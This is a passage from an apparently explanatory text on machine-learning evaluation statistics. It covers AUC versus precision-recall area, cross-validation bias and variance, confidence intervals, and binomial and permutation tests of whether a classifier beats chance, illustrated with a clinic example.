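|---|---|---|
| AUC at any prevalence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
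| Area under the precision-recall curve, 50% prevalence | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 10% prevalence | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 1% prevalence | 0.26 | 0.03 |

A laboratory that can follow up only the highest-scoring cases should prefer C. C has the larger precision-recall area at every prevalence in the table, while the AUC cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

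### The case against

Richardson and colleagues respond that the ROC curve leaves out no information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at every point on the curve. The partial AUC also distinguishes C from D, and its value does not depend on prevalence.

Their simulations used 10,000 cases with 50%, 10% or 1% positives and three classifiers of different quality, repeated 1,000 times. Each classifier kept the same typical AUC at every prevalence, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. They tried to remove the effect of prevalence by subtracting the baseline, by dividing by it, and by rescaling the area between the baseline and 1. None of these worked, because that effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Precision-recall areas from two hospitals with different prevalences are therefore not comparable. A study that recruits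 equal numbers of ill and healthy people will report a much larger precision-recall area than the same classifier would achieve in screening.

The AUC is stable only if the added negatives resemble those already in the data. Suppose the clinic's classifier has an AUC of 0.85, and the clinic adds 1,800 healthy people who all score below every ill patient. The number of wrongly ordered pairs stays the same while the total number of pairs grows elevenfold, so the AUC rises to 0.986. The precision-recall curve does not change. Richardson and colleagues think this explains why some ecologists found the AUC inflated. When ecologists predict where a species lives, extending the map can add many obviously unsuitable places. The higher AUC then correctly reflects an easier task, but a reader could mistake it for a sign of a better classifier.

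McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that class imbalance is the wrong reason to choose between the two areas. They write both as averages over the scores t of the positive cases:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − φ) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scored above t]

Precision divides by the number of cases flagged, so a false positive lowers it more at high thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases. Suppose eight patients are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the ill ones are second, third and fifth. Swapping the first and second patients would correct one wrongly ordered pair, as would swapping the fourth and fifth, so either swap raises the AUC by 0.07. Average precision rises by 0.17 with the first swap but by only 0.05 with the second.

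Whether mistakes among the highest-scoring cases deserve more weight depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for choosing molecules to test in an expensive laboratory, where only the highest scorers matter. For early cancer screening they recommend the AUC, because the ill people most at risk of being missed have low scores. This is a stronger reason to avoid the precision-recall area than to use the AUC, which gives low-scoring patients no extra weight either. A clinic that must find at least 95% of cases would learn more from the false positive rate at that recall.

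The precision-recall area can also favour groups in which the disease is more common, because more of their members have high scores. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues gave two groups prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step, they tried 15 small random changes to the order of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by overall AUC improved the AUC in both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area lowered it in the 1% group. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results when the groups had similar prevalences, though the bias tended to grow with the difference in prevalence.

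Despite these drawbacks, many researchers treat the precision-recall area as the standard choice for imbalanced data. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that called it the better measure for such data. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common mistaken citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but did not say that its area was better than the AUC.

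McDermott and colleagues add that a high AUC that makes a classifier look better than it is does no harm when the purpose is only to rank classifiers. It can still mislead a doctor who takes an AUC of 0.95 to mean that most positive results will be right. The clinic can avoid this by reporting the AUC alongside the precision it expects at its chosen threshold, given how common the condition is among its future patients.

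### Averaging or pooling the AUC in cross-validation

In cross-validation, a researcher can calculate the AUC within each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds and calculate one AUC. Forman and Scholz pointed out in 2010 that papers and software packages were using incompatible methods.

The results can differ because pooling compares scores from different classifiers. Suppose that in one fold the ill patients score 0.9 and 0.8 and the healthy ones 0.7 and 0.6. In another fold, a classifier that gives lower scores overall assigns 0.5 and 0.4 to the ill and 0.3 and 0.2 to the healthy. The ranking is perfect in both folds, so the averaged AUC is 1. After pooling, the two healthy patients from the first fold outscore the two ill patients from the second, and the AUC drops to 12/16 = 0.75.

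Averaging avoids such comparisons but leaves out pairs split between folds. O'Connell and Speiser show that the variance from these missing pairs is larger for rare outcomes. Other things being equal, this variance is proportional to 1/[φ(1 − φ)], which makes it about 2.8 times as large at the clinic's 10% prevalence as with equal classes. Class imbalance can therefore make the AUC estimate less precise, although it does not change the true AUC.

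### The leave-one-out trap

Each fold of leave-one-out cross-validation contains only one patient, so it has no pairs to compare, and researchers have to pool the scores across folds. Pooling can badly distort the area under the curve. Suppose an algorithm ignores the measurements of ten ill and ten healthy patients and predicts the share of ill patients in its training set. It gives each ill patient a score of 9/19 and each healthy patient 10/19, so the pooled area is 0, although an uninformative algorithm should get 0.5.

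- When the test patient is ill, the training set has 9 ill patients out of 19, and the prediction is 0.474.
- When the test patient is healthy, the training set has 10 ill patients out of 19, and the prediction is 0.526.

Every healthy patient scores higher than every ill one, so the pooled AUC is 0. The algorithm uses no information about individual patients, so its AUC should be 0.5. Kohavi's algorithm that always predicted the most common iris species failed for the same reason. Reversing the sign of the predictions would produce an equally meaningless AUC of 1.

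Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this effect distributional bias and show that it also distorts the scores of ordinary algorithms. They used random measurements and random labels, so a fair AUC would average 0.5. With leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48. The logistic regression models used a penalty that pulls predictions towards the average label in the training set, and leaving a patient out moves that average away from the patient's own label.

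The bias usually makes a classifier look worse than it is, and it can also lead researchers to choose the wrong settings. On the same kind of random data, Austin and colleagues found an AUC of 0 with strong penalties and about 0.48 with the weakest. A researcher tuning the penalty by leave-one-out would therefore tend to make it too weak. On real data about complications of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out did favour a much weaker penalty than a corrected method did.

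Larger folds reduce the bias, and exact stratification removes it. Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time from random data. When 20% of cases were positive, each stratified fold could contain exactly one positive, so the average AUC was 0.50. When 10% were positive, exact stratification was impossible, and the AUC stayed below 0.45. The clinic's ten folds are exactly stratified. If there were 23 ill patients, they could not be divided equally among the folds, and a pooled AUC could again be too low.

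The team proposes a rebalanced version for researchers who want to keep leave-one-out. Each time a patient is left out, the researcher also removes one randomly chosen patient of the opposite class from the training set. With ten ill and ten healthy patients, every training set then has nine of each. On random data, this brought the average AUC back to 0.5. On 49 public data sets, each cut to 50 cases, the median AUC of logistic regression was 0.81 with rebalancing and 0.74 without. Some data sets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. The bias matters most when the signal is weak, and the corrections were much smaller in four analyses based on published medical studies, at 0.005 to 0.021.

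Austin and colleagues advise against standardising each classifier's scores before pooling them. For a nearest-neighbour method that could predict only 0 or 1, the training average used in standardising revealed the left-out patient's class. This leak produced AUCs above 0.8 on random data with very unequal classes.

### Leave-pair-out cross-validation

Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids both the bias and the problem of comparing scores from different classifiers. The researcher holds out one ill and one healthy patient, trains the classifier on everyone else, and checks whether the ill patient gets the higher score. This is repeated for every possible pair, and the AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, with ties counting half. O'Connell and Speiser trace the method to Yousef and colleagues (2005) and Airola and colleagues (2011).

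In the example with ten ill and ten healthy patients, every training set has nine of each. The algorithm that predicts the training-set share therefore gives both held-out patients 0.5, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, as it should be. The method also uses every pair, so the result does not depend on a random division into folds.

Its drawback is the number of fits. Twenty patients require 100 fits, and the clinic's 200 patients require 20 × 180 = 3,600, compared with 200 for leave-one-out. That is feasible for logistic regression but may not be for a slow algorithm. With a slow algorithm, the clinic could instead average the within-fold AUC over ten repetitions of stratified ten-fold cross-validation, which takes 100 fits.

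## What does a cross-validation score estimate, and how uncertain is it?

The clinic's stratified ten-fold cross-validation gave an error rate of 12%. Before putting an interval around this figure, the clinic has to decide which of three true error rates the interval should cover. The table gives an invented value for each, as if the clinic could test its classifiers on unlimited new patients.

| Target | In symbols | Supposed true value |
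|---|---|---|
| Error of the classifier in hand, fitted to all 200 patients | R(A(T)) | 11.3% |
| Average error of the algorithm over training sets of 200 patients | E(A) | 12.0% |
| Average error of the ten classifiers fitted in the run | (1/10) × Σ_j R(f_j) | 12.6% |

The first two targets are the errors that Cao and Stringer distinguish. Nobody plans to use the ten classifiers behind the third target, but statisticians find it the easiest of the three to build valid intervals for. Like the first target, the third would change if the clinic had recruited other patients.

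Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, complain that authors often propose an interval without stating which target it should cover. The choice of target makes little difference for algorithms whose error levels off quickly as the training set grows, but the first two targets can differ substantially for flexible methods such as random forests with many measurements.

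### Why the score may not track the classifier in hand

The 12% may not describe the classifier the clinic has just fitted, although it seems natural to read it that way. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that this reading is wrong for one important case, linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the training data. They assumed that the outcome is a weighted sum of the measurements plus normally distributed noise of constant spread, and they measured performance by squared error.

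The simplest model of this kind uses no measurements and predicts the training average for everyone. Suppose three patients have outcomes of 2, 4 and 6. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts 5, 4 and 3 for them, so the squared errors are 9, 0 and 9, and the score is their average, 6. If the outcomes were 12, 14 and 16 instead, every prediction would also rise by 10 and the score would still be 6, because it depends only on how the outcomes are spread around their own average. But the fitted model's true error depends on how far its prediction is from the population mean. If that mean is 4, the model fitted to the first sample predicts it exactly, while the model fitted to the second predicts 14, which is 10 too high.

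If a researcher adds a weighted sum of each patient's measurements to that patient's outcome, using the same weights for everyone, least squares absorbs the change into the coefficients. Every held-out prediction shifts by the same amount as the outcome it is meant to match, so the cross-validation errors stay the same. The score therefore depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the values fitted to the full data, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. In a linear model with normal noise, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent given the measurements, so the score and the true error are too.

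So if a second clinic's patients had exactly the same measurements but newly drawn outcomes, that clinic's cross-validation score would be just as informative about the first clinic's fitted model as the first clinic's own score.

The proof holds the measured values fixed, but letting them vary makes little difference. Bates and colleagues showed that the correlation between the score and the fitted model's true error goes to zero as the numbers of cases and measurements grow in proportion. If only the number of cases grows, the targets converge so quickly that the distinction between them stops mattering.

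The result also applies to other ways of estimating a least-squares model's error, including the bootstrap and a hold-out test followed by refitting on all the data. It does not strictly apply to classifiers. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the correlation between the score and the fitted classifier's error was small, though larger than for least squares. The score was slightly more precise as an estimate of the algorithm's average error. With penalised regression, the score was weakly correlated with the fitted model's error. The clinic should therefore treat 12% mainly as an estimate of its algorithm's average error. It can still build an interval for its own classifier's error, but that interval has to be wider, at least in the linear case.

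### Why results from different folds are not independent

The usual way to estimate the score's uncertainty is to treat the 200 test results as independent and divide their standard deviation by √n. For the clinic, this gives a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 percentage points.

The results are not independent. The clinic tests the same classifier on every patient in a fold, so an unlucky training set raises the error for all of them. Results from different folds are also related, because any two classifiers share 160 of their 180 training patients, and each patient helps train the classifiers that the clinic tests on the other folds.

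Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that only three numbers are needed to describe this dependence. With n cases and m cases per fold, the variance of the score is

Var(CV) = (1/n) × σ² + ((m − 1)/n) × ω + ((n − m)/n) × γ

where σ² is the variance of a single test result, ω is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two results in different folds. The naive formula keeps only the first term.

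Even tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs of patients. For the clinic, n is 200 and m is 20. If ω and γ were each 0.5% of σ², the variance would be 1 + 199 × 0.005 ≈ 2 times the naive value, and the standard error would rise from 2.3 to 3.2 points.

### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

The obvious remedy is to estimate ω and γ from the test results and put them into the formula. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no method of this kind can be unbiased for every distribution of the data. The proof is short. Write e_i for the result on case i and μ for its expected value. Since a variance is made up of squares and products, only averages of squares and products of the results can help to estimate it, and these have just three possible expected values:

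- σ² + μ² for the square of one result
- ω + μ² for the product of two results in the same fold
- γ + μ² for the product of two results in different folds

Suppose an estimator gives these three averages the weights a, b and c. To match the variance formula, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the formula does not contain μ², which cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

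If chance raises all 200 results together, the effect is indistinguishable from a higher true error rate. A single run gives only one average, which is not enough to determine how much that average would vary.

Repeating cross-validation on the same patients does not show how much the score might change with 200 different patients. The repeated scores differ only because each run splits the patients into different folds, which O'Connell and Speiser call split noise.

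The theorem does not rule out estimators that are only slightly biased, rely on further assumptions or use additional fits. The size of the naive formula's bias depends on the problem. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated least-squares regression with 30 measurements and ten folds. With well-behaved data, the covariance between folds contributed a great deal to the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When 5% of cases were outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 cases per coefficient. The covariances are usually positive, which makes naive intervals too narrow, but O'Connell and Speiser show that the terms the naive formula omits can also be negative.

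### How badly naive intervals can fail

Bates and colleagues tested naive cross-validation intervals in a deliberately difficult setting. Each simulated data set had 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the class, and even the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted logistic regression with a LASSO penalty and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The naive intervals were meant to miss the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. On average, the naive variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 (√2.65) times as wide.

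They then proposed a way to estimate the typical error of the score from the data. They call it nested cross-validation, a name that more often refers to an inner loop for choosing an algorithm's settings. Their method serves a different purpose. For the clinic, it would work like this:

1. Set aside one fold of 20 patients and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 180. This gives an inner score.
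2. Train a classifier on all 180 patients and measure its error rate on the 20 set aside.
3. Record the squared gap between the inner score and this held-out error rate. Also record the variance of the 20 results divided by 20, which estimates how much of the gap is due to testing on so few patients.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds. Average the squared gaps, average the variances, and subtract the second average from the first.

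The subtraction works because the gap in step 3 has two causes. The inner score may misestimate how well the classifier predicts, and the 20 held-out patients may be unrepresentative. The held-out patients were not used to compute the inner score, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up to the mean square of the gap. Subtracting the part due to the held-out patients leaves the mean squared error of the inner score.

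Suppose the clinic's squared gaps averaged 0.0070 and the variances averaged 0.0056, a difference of 0.0014. Bates and colleagues multiply this difference by 9/10 because the full sample is larger than the 180 patients in the inner runs. The result is 0.00126, and its square root gives a typical error of 3.5 points, compared with the naive standard error of 2.3 points. Their final interval also corrects the score for the smaller training sets.

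The method can do what one run of cross-validation cannot because it compares scores with results on patients who were not used to compute them. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions, which required about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. This took only ten seconds on a personal computer for the example with 90 cases, but it would be infeasible for a large neural network. The resulting interval is for the error of the classifier in hand, despite the finding that the score estimates the algorithm's average error more precisely. They chose this target because the subtraction works for it, and they did not know of an equivalent for the average error.

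The table shows how often the intervals in their classification experiments failed to contain the error of the specific classifier being evaluated. The intended miss rate was 10% throughout. The crop data are real radar measurements of corn and oat fields. The team drew small samples from these data and used the rest to find each classifier's true error.

| Data | Cases | Naive intervals missed | Nested intervals missed | Width of nested relative to naive |
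|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 features, weaker signal | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, 20 features, stronger signal | 100 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Simulated, 1,000 unrelated features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 1,000 unrelated features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated, 1,000 correlated features | 90 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Crops, 174 features | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crops, 174 features | 100 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

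Nested intervals came closer to the intended rate in nearly every row, though they still missed too often with 90 cases and 1,000 features. The naive intervals did only slightly worse than intended on the crop data with 100 cases, so how badly they fail varies. A single split into 80% for training and 20% for testing avoids the dependence between folds, but it gave intervals around twice as wide as the naive ones because it tested on fewer cases.

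### An interval for 80% accuracy on 100 cases

Suppose ten-fold cross-validation on 100 cases gives an accuracy of 80%. The naive standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

so the naive 95% interval is 80% ± 7.8 points, or about 72% to 88%. Widening it by the factor of 1.6 from the first simulation gives 80% ± 12.5 points, or about 67% to 93%.

That factor comes from one simulation, with 90 cases, 1,000 features and a particular algorithm, so it is not a general correction. The ratios in the table above range from 1.2 to 1.8, and an analyst with few measurements and a simple algorithm may need to widen the interval less than one with thousands of gene activities. The wider interval is best taken as a warning of how uncertain the 80% could be when measurements greatly outnumber cases.

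The clinic has only a few measurements per patient, so its naive interval for accuracy, about 83% to 93%, probably isn't much too narrow. Its estimate of the share of ill patients caught is far less certain. The classifiers found 14 of the 20 ill patients, which gives a standard 95% interval of 46% to 88% even if all the results were independent.

### Error bars in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers met this problem early because scanning is expensive and their samples were small. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) collected 642 studies that used brain scans to predict things such as psychiatric diagnoses. Their median sample size was 89. He compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on separate data, using real brain scans and simulations with two equally common classes and a true accuracy near 75%. From these comparisons he estimated rough bounds that would contain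 about 90% of the errors in cross-validated accuracy.

| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in cross-validated accuracy, in percentage points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

With 100 independent test results, chance alone would give bounds of about ±7 points. The remaining error comes from retraining and from correlations between scans. Varoquaux also found that formulas based on the spread of scores across folds gave bounds that were at least 30% too narrow.

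When error bars are wide, researchers can more easily report effects that do not exist. Varoquaux took scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method should have predicted better than chance. He then ran nearly 50 standard variants of the analysis. Their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% with only four. A researcher who tried several variants and reported only the best could easily have published a false finding. This may help explain why, in the reviews Varoquaux examined, studies with small samples usually reported higher accuracies than studies with large ones, though larger samples are also more varied, which can make prediction harder.

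His bounds are still useful for checking a published accuracy, but they are rules of thumb from one field. He warned that the true errors could be significantly larger when observations are correlated or classifiers are very unstable.

### When simple intervals are valid

Naive intervals can be valid in large samples if the algorithm is stable. Roughly, this means that replacing one training case hardly changes the classifier's performance on a new case, and that this change shrinks fast enough as the data grow. The exact condition depends on which quantity the interval is meant to cover.

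Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved that under such conditions the score is approximately normal in large samples, which makes accurate intervals possible. One of their results covers the algorithm's average error at the training-set size used in cross-validation. The variance must then include the variation from retraining, and their method of estimating it takes a lot of computation. The researcher runs cross-validation on half of the data, then repeats it after swapping in each case from the other half, one at a time. For the clinic, this means 1,010 fits on training sets of only 90 patients.

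Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, needed only weaker conditions because they chose the third target, the average error of the k classifiers fitted in the run. If one training set happens to produce a poor classifier, the target rises along with the score, so the interval does not need to allow for this variation. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from which patients each classifier was tested on. Under weak stability, the dependence between these chance deviations becomes negligible, and a simple standard error calculated from the test results is valid, including for leave-one-out.

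*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) derives the result for the fixed target with simpler assumptions and a much shorter argument than Austern and Zhou's. O'Connell and Speiser add that retraining contributes nothing to the leading part of the variance when the algorithm minimises the same smooth loss that the researcher reports. In large samples, the naive standard error is therefore right for ordinary logistic regression judged by log loss, but generally not when the regression is judged by its Brier score. They show that two common variance formulas for the AUC, including DeLong's, also leave out the effect of retraining because they treat the fitted classifiers as given.

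These theorems describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, so they don't establish how large a sample is needed in practice. Bates and colleagues suspect that stability fails in settings like theirs, with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Even for least squares with 20 features, naive intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases. Bates and colleagues expect naive intervals to do better with more cases per feature and with stronger penalties.

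### Comparing the methods in a benchmark

Since proofs are scarce, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of building intervals by experiment. They used 19 prediction problems, 18 of them created for the study, with seven learning algorithms and eight loss functions. They counted how often each method's intervals contained the error of the trained classifier and how often they contained the algorithm's average error. They also recorded how wide the intervals were and how long they took to compute.

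Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found only two works that prove a practical method valid, one by Austern and Zhou and one by Bayle and colleagues. Both cover only hold-out tests and k-fold cross-validation, and only for targets, such as the error of classifiers trained on less than the full data, that differ slightly from the ones users usually care about. Most other methods adjust a naive formula based on a plausible argument. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues do not think the lack of a proof makes these methods useless, since a proof about very large samples may mean little for small ones.

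The interval of Bayle and colleagues performed very well in the benchmark, as it had in their own experiments. Those experiments used only two data sets and judged every method by how often it covered the third target, which the competing methods were not designed to cover. The benchmark also showed that training on less than the full data shifts intervals towards errors that are too high. A narrow interval can therefore miss its target because it is centred too high, and a better variance estimate would not fix that.

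The benchmark has gaps that matter to the clinic. It left out the AUC, because the AUC is not an average of losses on single cases. It also did not repeat each experiment with different random splits, so it does not show how much an interval might change if the clinic split its patients differently.

### How bad can the score be?

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) studied the worst case in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*. They used the rule that Kohavi tried on the iris data, which always predicts the most common label in its training set. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every classifier is wrong half the time, so all three targets are exactly 50% and any difference between the score and 50% is estimation error.

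They derived an exact formula for the score's mean squared error. For 100 cases, it gives the following typical errors (square roots of the mean squared error).

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Independent test set of 100 cases | 5.0 |
| 2 folds | 6.4 |
| 10 folds | 7.8 |
| 100 folds (leave-one-out) | 15.0 |

The problem arises when the two labels are almost equally common. Removing a fold can change the majority label in the remaining data to the one that is rarer in the fold, as happened in Kohavi's leave-one-out example. With more folds, the classifiers depend on nearly the same closely balanced label counts, so they tend to make errors together. The mean squared error is proportional to √k/n when the folds are large enough for the approximation to hold, so two folds give the lowest error here.

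With two folds, the mean squared error of the cross-validation score is about 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 times that of a score from an independent test set as large as the whole sample. Taking the square root, the typical error is only 1.28 times as large. The ratio of 1.64 is close to the factor of 1.6 for interval widths in Bates and colleagues' simulation only by coincidence.

Nachum and colleagues extended the result to every algorithm that chooses a rule with the fewest training mistakes from a set of at least two different rules. Each such algorithm behaves like the majority rule on some population. If the number of folds grows with the sample, cross-validation on n cases is therefore not guaranteed to estimate error as accurately as an independent test set of n cases.

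This is consistent with O'Connell and Speiser's finding that more folds need not make a score less stable. Their comparison of fold numbers assumes that the joint effects of several patients are small, but when the classes are nearly tied, a few labels can reverse every prediction. The worst case also requires unstratified folds. If the clinic's folds keep exactly the class proportions of the full data, removing a fold cannot reverse the majority vote.

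## How can one tell whether a classifier trained on little data beats chance?

With few test cases, a classifier that has learned nothing can still score well. If two classes are equally common, guessing is right half the time on average, but it has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 of 20 cases right. To show that a classifier beats chance, a researcher has to show that guessing would rarely do as well.

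### The binomial test on a separate test set

The simplest case is a classifier tested once on n new, independent cases from a population with two equally common classes. The null hypothesis is that the predictions have nothing to do with the classes, so each one is right with probability 1/2, like a coin toss. If the classifier gets s cases right, the p-value is the probability of at least s heads in n tosses:

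p = Σ_(i = s to n) C(n, i) × (1/2)^n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The test is one-sided because only scores above 50% count as evidence of learning. With 20 cases, 14 correct predictions give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021, so the lowest accuracy that is significant at the 5% level is 75%.

| Test cases | Lowest accuracy that passes | p-value at that accuracy | Power if true accuracy is 60% | Power if true accuracy is 70% |
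|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 0.021 | 13% | 42% |
| 100 | 59% | 0.044 | 62% | 99% |
| 1,000 | about 53% | 0.047 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Calling every patient healthy is right 90% of the time, so the clinic cannot use 50% as its baseline. Some researchers use balanced accuracy instead, because guessing scores 50% on it however common the disease is. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of models that classify brain signals, reports balanced accuracy and marks scores that do not exceed a binomial threshold for the sample size.

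When classes differ in size, a threshold for beating chance that is based on the total number of cases is too low for balanced accuracy. If the clinic classified each of its 200 patients by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would be 3.5 percentage points for accuracy and 5.9 for balanced accuracy, because half of balanced accuracy depends on only 20 ill patients.

### High scores from random numbers

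Brain researchers often have fewer than 100 recordings to classify. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, showed that with so few samples, a classifier can score well above chance even on random data. They generated 100 data sets of random numbers, assigned the classes arbitrarily, and ran stratified ten-fold cross-validation with three types of algorithm. In small samples, some accuracies reached 70% with two classes, where guessing averages 50%, and 50% with four classes, where guessing averages 25%.

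Changing the cross-validation settings did not help, because the high scores came from having few cases. Five folds gave about the same spread of scores as ten, leave-one-out gave a wider spread, and repeating the procedure 20 times made almost no difference.

Combrisson and Jerbi also used real brain signals, recorded from eight people in the moments before a task began. They labelled four people's recordings arbitrarily and the other four's by what happened afterwards. The signals should not have revealed the labels in either case, but the accuracies in small samples again strayed far from 50%.

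Combrisson and Jerbi describe 50% as a "theoretical" chance level that holds only for infinite samples. This can be misread, because random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50% at any sample size. A larger sample only brings individual scores closer to 50%. Their look-up table lists thresholds of 70% for 20 cases and 58% for 100, but a score must exceed these values to pass, so the lowest passing scores are the 75% and 59% given above.

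### Why the binomial test fails on cross-validated predictions

The binomial test assumes that predictions are independent, but cross-validated predictions are not. On uninformative data, cross-validated accuracy can therefore vary more than the results of coin tosses would, and with leave-one-out cross-validation it can average well below 50%.

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, demonstrated the problem with simulated brain scans. In the experiment they simulated, a person alternated between two conditions in 32-second blocks, with 15 blocks of each, while a scanner recorded the activity of 512 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) every two seconds. The activity was pure noise, so any significant result was a false positive. Schreiber and Krekelberg held out one block from each condition at a time, trained the classifier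 on the rest, and averaged the accuracies over the 15 test sets.

Schreiber and Krekelberg ran a binomial test on 1,000 simulated experiments, treating the 15 test sets in each as 15 coin tosses. The test never rejected the null hypothesis, though a correct test would have done so in about 50 experiments (5%). When they instead tested each block ten times, pairing it with a different block from the other condition each time, and counted 150 tosses, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 16% of the experiments.

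The threshold for passing is 80% with 15 tosses but only about 57% with 150. The first was too strict because each test set's accuracy was an average over several scans, which varies less than a single toss. The second was too lenient because retesting the same blocks adds no new data. A t-test comparing the average accuracy with 50% also gave too many false positives, even without repeated testing.

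Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, found the same kind of error even without correlation between successive scans. They simulated data sets of 10 to 100 independent cases and counted each cross-validated prediction once. The binomial test's Type I error rate still exceeded 5% and rose with the number of folds. The test also detected real differences more often than a permutation test, but any test can gain power by allowing more false positives.

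The size of the error depends on the data and the algorithm. On Combrisson and Jerbi's random numbers, binomial thresholds were only slightly lower than permutation-test thresholds. A rule of thumb in course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) is to use the binomial test if there is no cross-validation and a permutation test if there is.

### The permutation test

A permutation test does not require a formula for how scores vary by chance. The researcher measures this variation by repeatedly destroying any link between the measurements and the classes. Golland and Fischl proposed this for classifiers of medical scans in 2003. For the clinic, it would work as follows:

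1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the score, for example the AUC averaged over ten stratified folds.
2. Shuffle the 200 labels among the patients, leaving each patient's measurements as they are. There are still 20 "ill" patients, but they are now a random 20.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled data. This includes dividing the patients into stratified folds, selecting variables, choosing settings and training.
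4. Record the new score, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffled scores match or beat the real one, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The formula adds one to both counts because the real labelling is also a possible result of shuffling. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 scores, apart from ties. Without the added one, a researcher who ran 99 shuffles and found no score as high as the real one would report a p-value of zero instead of 0.01.

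Researchers are most tempted to shorten step 3. Suppose the clinic had 1,000 measurements per patient and used all the labels to pick the five most promising before shuffling. This choice would raise the real score but not the shuffled scores, so the p-value would be too small. Rerunning the selection after every shuffle gives the shuffled scores the same advantage. The test is then valid even if the procedure inflates the score, but an inflated score still overstates the classifier's accuracy, even when the p-value is low.

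The test can take a lot of computing time. With 1,000 shuffles, ten-fold cross-validation requires 10,000 fits. If the clinic also chose among 20 settings by five-fold cross-validation inside each training set, it would need about a million. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) describes repeating the full procedure, including the choice of settings, after each shuffle. It used 200 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

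Keeping the predictions fixed and shuffling only the true labels of the test cases takes much less computation. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) used this method for a classifier that identifies which digit a person is silently saying from magnetic recordings of the brain. The classifier was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test trials, and none of 100,000 shuffles matched that accuracy. The method suits a separate test set, where it tests one fitted classifier. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which applied it within cross-validation folds, notes that it does not measure the variation that comes from training. Across folds, it also does not account for each case's label having helped to train the classifiers that predicted cases in other folds.

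In two-class problems, scores from shuffled labels need not average 50%. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), Adeika and Osuagwu found an average of 49.1% when they trained and tested on the same person's recordings. They conclude that p-values from such shuffles are too small. That seems too pessimistic if the null hypothesis is that signals and labels have no link. Under that hypothesis, the real score has the same slight downward bias as the shuffled ones, so the comparison is fair.

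### Two null hypotheses

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two permutation tests. The first is the test described above, and its null hypothesis is that the measurements and the classes are independent. Rejecting it shows that the data contain some link between the two and that the classifier uses it. The link may be weak, since with enough cases even a slight one gives a low p-value.

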